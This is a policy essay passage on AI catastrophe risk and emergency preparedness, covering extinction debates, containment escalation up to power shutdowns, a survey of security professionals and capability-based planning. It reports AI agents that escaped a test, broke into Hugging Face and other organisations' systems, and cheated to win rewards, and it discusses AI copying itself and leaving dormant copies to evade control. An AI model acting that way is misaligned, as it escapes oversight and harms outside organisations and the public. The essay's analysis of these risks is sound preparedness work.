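In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing defenders of technological progress object to how both sides talk about AI. They are sceptical of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and would rather examine each route to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. They expect most dangers to be familiar ones, such as criminals or governments using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks.

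One of their examples is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though a war could kill hundreds of millions. It thought potent greenhouse gases could plausibly cause extinction if AI could secretly make enough of them. The two authors ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a government should want to prevent a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war even if some people would survive.

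The Breakthrough authors also disagree with Christiano about the Hugging Face attack. He thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not treat people as obstacles. The Breakthrough authors point out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, set impossible tasks and confined the agents badly. They compare the test to a flight in which engineers push a prototype until it fails.

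Both accounts attribute the incidents to training that rewarded agents for high scores, including scores they got by cheating. They disagree about whether the habit of cheating will become more dangerous as agents become more capable. The Breakthrough paper is right that the best-known incidents involved models in training or testing rather than products on sale. But the agents broke into real systems belonging to other organisations, and a regulator who examined only finished products would have missed these incidents. Amodei's proposal to assess models before companies train and use them internally would close that gap.

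Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different objection in October 2026. They think most people warning of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and that the warnings crowd out more practical safety work. They agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. In 2019 an expert panel put the cost of adequate pandemic preparedness at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and governments still have not paid it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a cascade of failures could take down much of the internet for a long time, and that security experts hardly study the possibility.

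They observe that the July break-in received a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and his talk of extinction received far more. That is good evidence of what journalists cover, but weaker evidence that practical measures lost out. Governments neglected pandemics for years before anyone outside a small circle talked about AI and extinction. The White House accord followed the publicity about Coxon within weeks, and its deadlines concern two practical measures, auditors and controls on agents. The publicity may have helped bring these measures about.

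A related worry is that treating AI as a security contest makes it one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could start one, and that competitors would then neglect safety. American policy has since moved in this direction. Trump chose the country's intelligence chief to lead its AI task force, and the Justice Department set up another task force to protect American leadership from foreign misuse, as the law firm Bracewell describes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Warnings that AI could overthrow governments may also encourage a race, since every government will want to be the first to have a technology that powerful.

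China was building up its AI industry before this, so gentler language would not end the competition. The rivalry has also not prevented all cooperation, since the leaders agreed on human control of military operations three days after the United States tightened the chip limits. Language probably matters most for decisions that have not yet been made, such as whether a government interprets a foreign laboratory's pause as prudence or a trick.

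Those who fear extinction have a strong answer to critics who give priority to familiar dangers. Resilience depends on survivors, which limits Wildavsky's argument, and extinction would leave none. People might also never regain control from AI systems that took it. A Chinese lead could do lasting damage too, but countries have often recovered from falling behind. This difference justifies giving up more to avoid a small chance of losing control than to avoid the same chance of an ordinary disaster.

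The case for slowing frontier AI depends on whether a given measure would reduce the chance of disaster. A six-week delay at one company would probably reduce it very little. A law covering every American developer might do more, but Chinese developers could build similar models within a year. The law would mostly postpone the danger unless they adopted the safeguards American companies had developed in the meantime. American companies therefore have a reason to share their safety methods with Chinese competitors, even while they guard the models themselves.

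## Planning the government's response to an AI emergency

Governments may never agree to slow frontier AI, and a slowdown might not prevent a disaster. Officials may therefore have to respond to an AI emergency, and they can prepare for one without first agreeing on how fast the technology should advance.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urged Washington to start preparing for an AI emergency, arguing that national security leaders seldom get to choose their problems. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until al-Qaeda attacked in September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to pull out of the Middle East when revolutions spread across the Arab world. Joe Biden's administration hoped for predictable relations with Moscow so that it could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the trends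 behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take.

Chorev and Predd treat a frightening scenario as a reason to have a plan ready. This differs from Cheney's rule of treating a 1% danger as a certainty, which their article's title brings to mind. They admit that nobody can know how AI will develop, and they want officials to debate rival strategies with humility. Officials who put the chance of an AI crisis at 1% and those who put it at 20% can both support a contingency plan, because it costs far less than a war or a ban.

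A contingency plan may be of little use if it fits only the crisis its writers imagined. When Covid-19 reached Britain in 2020, officials had a plan for influenza and abandoned it almost at once. The best preparations for AI would help in several kinds of emergency. To identify them, a government has to work out what a response would involve.

### From detection to recovery

If AI agents break out of a company's test and start copying themselves onto rented computers, someone has to notice, confirm it and tell an agency that has the legal power to shut those computers down. The agency has to know which computers to shut down. Technicians then have to remove every copy before they restore service. Meanwhile, hospitals and water companies have to keep working without the systems the agency has shut down.

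*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on the later steps. It uses the International AI Safety Report 2026's definition of loss of control, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher defines containment as denying an AI system the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it needs to operate.

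The right response depends on whether the AI system is working against the responders. If trading agents from several companies react to one another so fast that they drain a market of money, disconnecting them from one another ends the problem. For accidents like this, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. An AI system that was trying to escape control would adapt to such measures. He proposes meeting that danger with a planned escalation, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and computing power and, as a last resort, shutting down the electricity supply. Responders would have to eliminate the system before relaxing any of these measures, because it might have left dormant copies on other machines.

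A shutdown could itself be a catastrophe. A long power cut would stop life-support equipment and disrupt supplies of food and medicine, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing to act if they knew society could endure the shutdown.

The break-even formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose switching off a region's data centres would cost $20 billion and avert half of the $1 trillion of damage that a runaway AI system would otherwise do. The shutdown would be worth ordering if the alarm were more than 4% likely to be real. If banks and hospitals could keep running without the data centres, and this cut the cost to $5 billion, the threshold would drop to 1%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, which would help in a crisis that left no time to gather more.

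But if officials acted on alarms that were only 4% likely to be real, 24 out of 25 shutdowns would be unnecessary. At 1%, 99 out of 100 would be. The public would not put up with many such mistakes. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and holds that a response should work even when detection is poor. That is reasonable for a circuit breaker that resets in minutes, but not for a measure that blacks out a city.

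### Authority, fallbacks and communications

Local responders may not know what they are allowed to switch off. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson (2026) points out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that their authority is much less clear if they only suspect that an AI agent in a working data centre is disrupting the local grid. One data centre may run software for many customers, and its operator may be unable to tell which customer's agent is causing the trouble. Participants in crisis exercises at RAND, where Jackson works, ran into this problem. He warns that unless data centre operators and emergency services prepare together, they may be unable to work out in time what to shut down.

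Jackson wants operators to develop ways to isolate one customer's system, and wants state and local governments to check their legal powers before an emergency. He also wants infrastructure companies to keep manual or older methods, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. A company that redesigns its operations to depend entirely on AI will have nothing to fall back on when the AI fails.

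An ordinary software failure in 2024 gave a sense of the scale. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and technicians had to repair the machines by hand. Jackson cites estimates that the failure cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

Some of the planning for cyber attacks would also be useful in an AI emergency. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the American government, advises infrastructure operators to prepare their staff to run systems manually during a long crisis. It also warns that operators tend to overrate their backup communications, since telephone calls may not get through in a long outage and a caller may be a deepfake. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* summarises a guide and a template that researchers wrote at the request of the cybersecurity agency CISA,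 which organisations that keep critical national services running can use to write their own contingency plans. A power company would need much the same plan if an AI agent caused an outage, though neither publication is specifically about AI.

### Preparations in Washington and London

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to improve the federal government's ability to respond to AI incidents. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Washington think tank CNAS, welcomes the plan but calls it a high-level blueprint that leaves open questions about authority and implementation. The report groups its recommendations under three headings.

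| Aim | What CNAS recommends |
|---|---|
| Know what is happening | Make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly; protect whistleblowers; plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail |
| Change policy quickly | Set up a working group led by the National Security Council and the White House science office; write contingency plans; report regularly to Congress |
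| Respond to incidents | Update CISA's response playbooks with AI companies; hold regular exercises; review every incident; share good practice with other countries, including adversaries |

CNAS presents these measures as a way to avoid heavy regulation. It argues that if the government waits for proof of harm, a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

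By December 2026, developers could offer the government early access to their models, the Super Intelligence Force had told companies to report incidents, and the United States had a channel for exchanging warnings with China. These measures should get information to officials sooner, but they do little to help contain an AI system that has already escaped. When officials wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June, they improvised by using export controls. That worked because Anthropic still controlled the models and chose to comply.

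California has required reports of serious AI incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues object that such laws assume whoever receives a report can trace the cause and contain the damage. They add that nobody has specified how the state would do so.

Britain already tests its emergency capabilities against national scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues consider these tests the only current way for a sudden AI emergency to enter British planning, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic problem. But no department is responsible for working out which capabilities such an emergency would require. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which focuses on describing five possible worlds rather than on what ministers would have to do in each.

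### What 111 security professionals expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who work in the field on how ready the United States is. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers invited 350 people, mostly through professional networks, and 111 took part. Of these, 87% had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years. Participants answered more than 70 questions, ranking threats, forecasting dates and estimating probabilities.

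The respondents thought the main weaknesses in the country's defences against AI threats were institutional. Asked where those defences fell short, 59% chose the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and business. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that the government could not test AI systems independently of the companies selling them. The respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI system as capable as a person in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

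The researchers also asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Of the respondents, 26% thought this difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system. Data collection ended on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so news of that incident did not cause these doubts.

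The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, even though that is a longer period. Many respondents must therefore expect incidents in which people lose control of an AI system but avoid the worst consequences, and a good response could help most in those incidents. However, the question about control was vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of a brief escape that did little harm.

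The survey's most striking claim rests on few answers, some of them ambiguous. The foreword says a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The figure is 61%, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people. Some of them chose the same range for both answers and may have thought the risk just acceptable. About 25 clearly put the risk above their own limit.

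Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worried insiders think than of what the security services as a whole think. The complaints about slow response and unclear law deserve more weight than the forecasts, because these respondents know from experience how their agencies work.

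### Which capabilities to build first

A government that accepts these criticisms still has to decide what to fix first. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, a small team on a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, applied capability-based planning, which does not require probabilities, to AI.

The team chose four kinds of danger: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions. For cyber attacks, they asked whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a published scenario to match each combination. This forces planners to consider different kinds of cases. The American government's earlier list of 15 planning scenarios included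 12 about terrorism, which biased its preparations toward terrorist attacks.

The team had 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). When several matched the same combination, they chose the more severe, so the collection includes disproportionately many disasters.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power. To rate a capability in a scenario, they first asked whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also graded how well it would work (negligible, partial or major effect) and how much harm it would do to others (low, significant or severe).

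A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The table shows the five rules the team tried, with three invented examples of capabilities rated indispensable in a scenario that threatens human extinction. Coordinating agencies has a partial effect and does little harm. Cutting off one company's model has a major effect and does significant harm. Shutting down every data centre also has a major effect but does severe harm.

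| Rule | A capability counts if it... | Coordinate agencies | Cut off one model | Shut down all data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Has at least a partial effect without severe harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decisive only | Has a major effect without severe harm | No | Yes | No |
| Do no harm | Has at least a partial effect and does little harm | Yes | No | No |
| No substitute | Is indispensable and has at least a partial effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
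| Worst case only | Meets the "no substitute" rule in an extinction scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For each rule, the team calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability passed. Getting government institutions to act quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except "decisive only", because coordination helps in most emergencies but seldom ends one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first with 32%.

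Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start work on coordination before its officials agree about risk. It could name a lead agency for each type of AI crisis and check that officials know whom to call at AI companies and in allied governments. That advice is sound and takes few resources to follow, but the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rules overlap and were likely to produce similar rankings. Anything that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" must also pass "no regret", and anything that passes "worst case only" must also pass "no substitute".

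In the pilot, containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure was the only kind of capability that the extinction scenarios required and lesser catastrophes did not. If further work confirms this, the extra cost of preparing for the worst case could be modest, because a government would have few additional capabilities to buy. But the team had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, so the finding applies only to the other three dangers.

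The team rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. A government that had 11 of them might then be little better off than one that had none. Even if a government had all 12, each had a 90% chance of working, and they failed independently, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 28% (0.9^12). Raising each capability's chance to 99% would raise the combined chance to 89%. In practice, a partial response may still save lives, which a yes-or-no rating of what is indispensable cannot show.

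Far fewer capabilities were indispensable for responding to biological attacks, and governments could improvise more of what they needed because health services and other institutions already exist. In one scenario about a race to build advanced AI, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The team thinks this may mean either that its list has a gap or that the problem is not one for emergency responders, in which case officials would have to prevent it.

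These results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They describe the rankings as tentative and say a full version would need thousands of expert judgements. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so it identifies the capabilities an emergency would require but doesn't assess which of them any country has. It also doesn't establish when officials should start paying for a capability. Its main use so far is to show that a government can compare preparations without first ranking the dangers by likelihood.

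### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments often neglect emergency preparations because no one sees the benefit until something goes wrong. In his July 2026 paper, Jackson gives a reason to prepare that might persuade officials who care mainly about beating China. He argues that the country that wins the AI race will be the one that gains the most from the technology after subtracting the damage from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

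The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and react too fast for anyone to step in. Companies are now adding AI agents to power grids, supply chains and other systems of this kind. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson compares the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries use it. He sets aside both extinction and limitless abundance, and describes four futures in between:

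- AI accidents are like occasional small fires, and the benefits far exceed the costs.
- The fires are larger or more frequent, and the benefits only slightly exceed the costs.
- Accidents spread like wildfires between companies and countries, and AI does slightly more harm than good.
- A firestorm of accidents, crime and unrest does far more damage than AI is worth.

An example with made-up numbers shows when better preparation is worthwhile. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 a year to the country that develops it first, and the same to a runner-up that gets it two years later. The runner-up handles accidents better, so it loses 5% less to them, the same advantage Jackson uses in his illustration.

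| Future | Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fires | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 160 years |
| Larger fires | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 4.4 years |
| Wildfires | 104 | −4 | 1.2 | At once |
| Firestorm | 200 | −100 | −90 | At once, but both lose heavily |

The last column counts years from when the runner-up gets the technology. A small advantage in handling accidents matters a great deal when harms and benefits are nearly equal, but hardly at all when accidents do little damage. In the first future, the runner-up would have to cut the damage from its accidents by 80% to catch up within ten years. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest for officials who already expect AI to do a lot of damage.

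The table leaves out what the runner-up spends on resilience. In the second future, its advantage is worth 4.5 a year, so a programme that costs more than that would leave it worse off. The table also assumes that the leader's accidents harm only the leader. Suppose that in the wildfire future they did 20 a year of harm to the runner-up during the two years before it has the technology. It would then start with a debt of 40, overtake the leader after about six years and break even after 33. Jackson acknowledges that such a debt could take a very long time to pay off.

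Many of the measures Jackson recommends are cheap. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake leads to ten unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. It can also restrict what the agent has access to, record what it does and keep a way to switch it off. But companies may spend too little on these precautions, because customers and suppliers bear some of the damage a company's agents cause. A careful company may also decide that precautions are pointless if its partners take none. Jackson mentions insurance, liability rules and cooperation between businesses as possible remedies.

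### A permanent lead or an accident without recovery

The runner-up catches up in the second future only because it eventually gets the same benefits as the leader. If the leader had a permanent advantage of just 4.5% in benefits, that would cancel the runner-up's advantage in handling accidents, and the runner-up would never catch up. A leader whose AI systems kept improving themselves might gain a far larger advantage.

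Jackson expects rivals to break any monopoly because they will have strong reasons to try, and he explicitly excludes futures in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage. Evidence from 2026 supports him so far, since Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of American ones, partly by copying. But officials who want to win the race often want to because they expect that gap to widen. Jackson's argument gives them a reason to prepare for accidents too, but not to slow AI development.

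An unrecoverable accident is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose that the second future also carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that ends everything of value for both countries, a loss of 10,000 to each on the same scale. The expected loss to each country is 100 a year, as much as all the benefits of AI. Handling ordinary accidents well does nothing to reduce it. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.95% would be worth 5 a year to each country, slightly more than the runner-up's whole advantage in handling ordinary accidents.

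Jackson writes that his choice of scenarios is no argument for ignoring the extremes or against prevention, and that measures built for smaller accidents might also help with larger ones. Some might stop a small failure from growing into an unrecoverable one. Gruetzemacher proposes measures for that purpose, such as physical switches for shutting down power plants, and autonomous machines that obey only cryptographically authorised commands. He hopes these would let people regain control, though with great losses, in some situations where they otherwise never could.

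Competition with a rival gives a government little reason to pay for such measures, because the rival would benefit just as much. It may even discourage cooperation. A country that sees resilience as an advantage over China has a reason to keep its best methods secret, including those that would help Chinese officials contain an escaped AI system.
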